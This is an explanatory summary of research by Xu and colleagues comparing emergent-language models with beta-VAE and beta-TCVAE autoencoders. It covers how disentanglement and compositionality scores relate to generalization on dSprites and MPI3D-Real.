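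Xu and colleagues compared emergent-language models, in which an encoder passes a message of discrete symbols to a decoder, with β-VAE and β-TCVAE, two variational autoencoders designed to produce disentangled vectors. In both autoencoders, a higher β puts more pressure on the network to disentangle its code. The researchers scored the autoencoders with four disentanglement metrics, including the mutual information gap and DCI, and the emergent languages with topsim.

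On dSprites, raising β increased the disentanglement scores but reduced generalization, and β = 0 usually gave the best results. The correlation between score and generalization was therefore absent or negative. For emergent languages, the rank correlation between topsim and generalization was below 0.5 on both datasets, so a moderate link is still possible. Xu and colleagues repeated the tests with a nonlinear readout and reached the same main conclusions.

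These correlations don't show that disentanglement itself is harmful. A higher β also limits how much information passes through the code, and no readout can recover a factor that the network has discarded. Comparing networks that preserve the same information but differ in disentanglement would be more informative. The topsim result has a different complication, because topsim scores the messages while the generalization test mainly measures how well the decoder can use them. Linear readouts worked poorly on the discrete messages, so the best results for emergent-language models came from the layer after the decoder had processed the message.

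Emergent-language models generalized better than the autoencoders, especially with few labels. On dSprites, they had the best results with 100 and 500 labelled images for predicting both categories such as shape and numerical factors such as position. On MPI3D-Real, their advantage was larger with half as many unlabelled images. The obvious compositional code would name the value of every factor in MPI3D-Real with seven symbols from a vocabulary of 100, but the models relied on longer or more varied messages.

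Their success may not come from compositional messages at all. During training, the encoder chooses its symbols partly at random, so the decoder has to cope with small variations in the message. When Xu and colleagues removed this randomness and fixed the message length, generalization got worse. This noise could make a representation more robust without making it more compositional.
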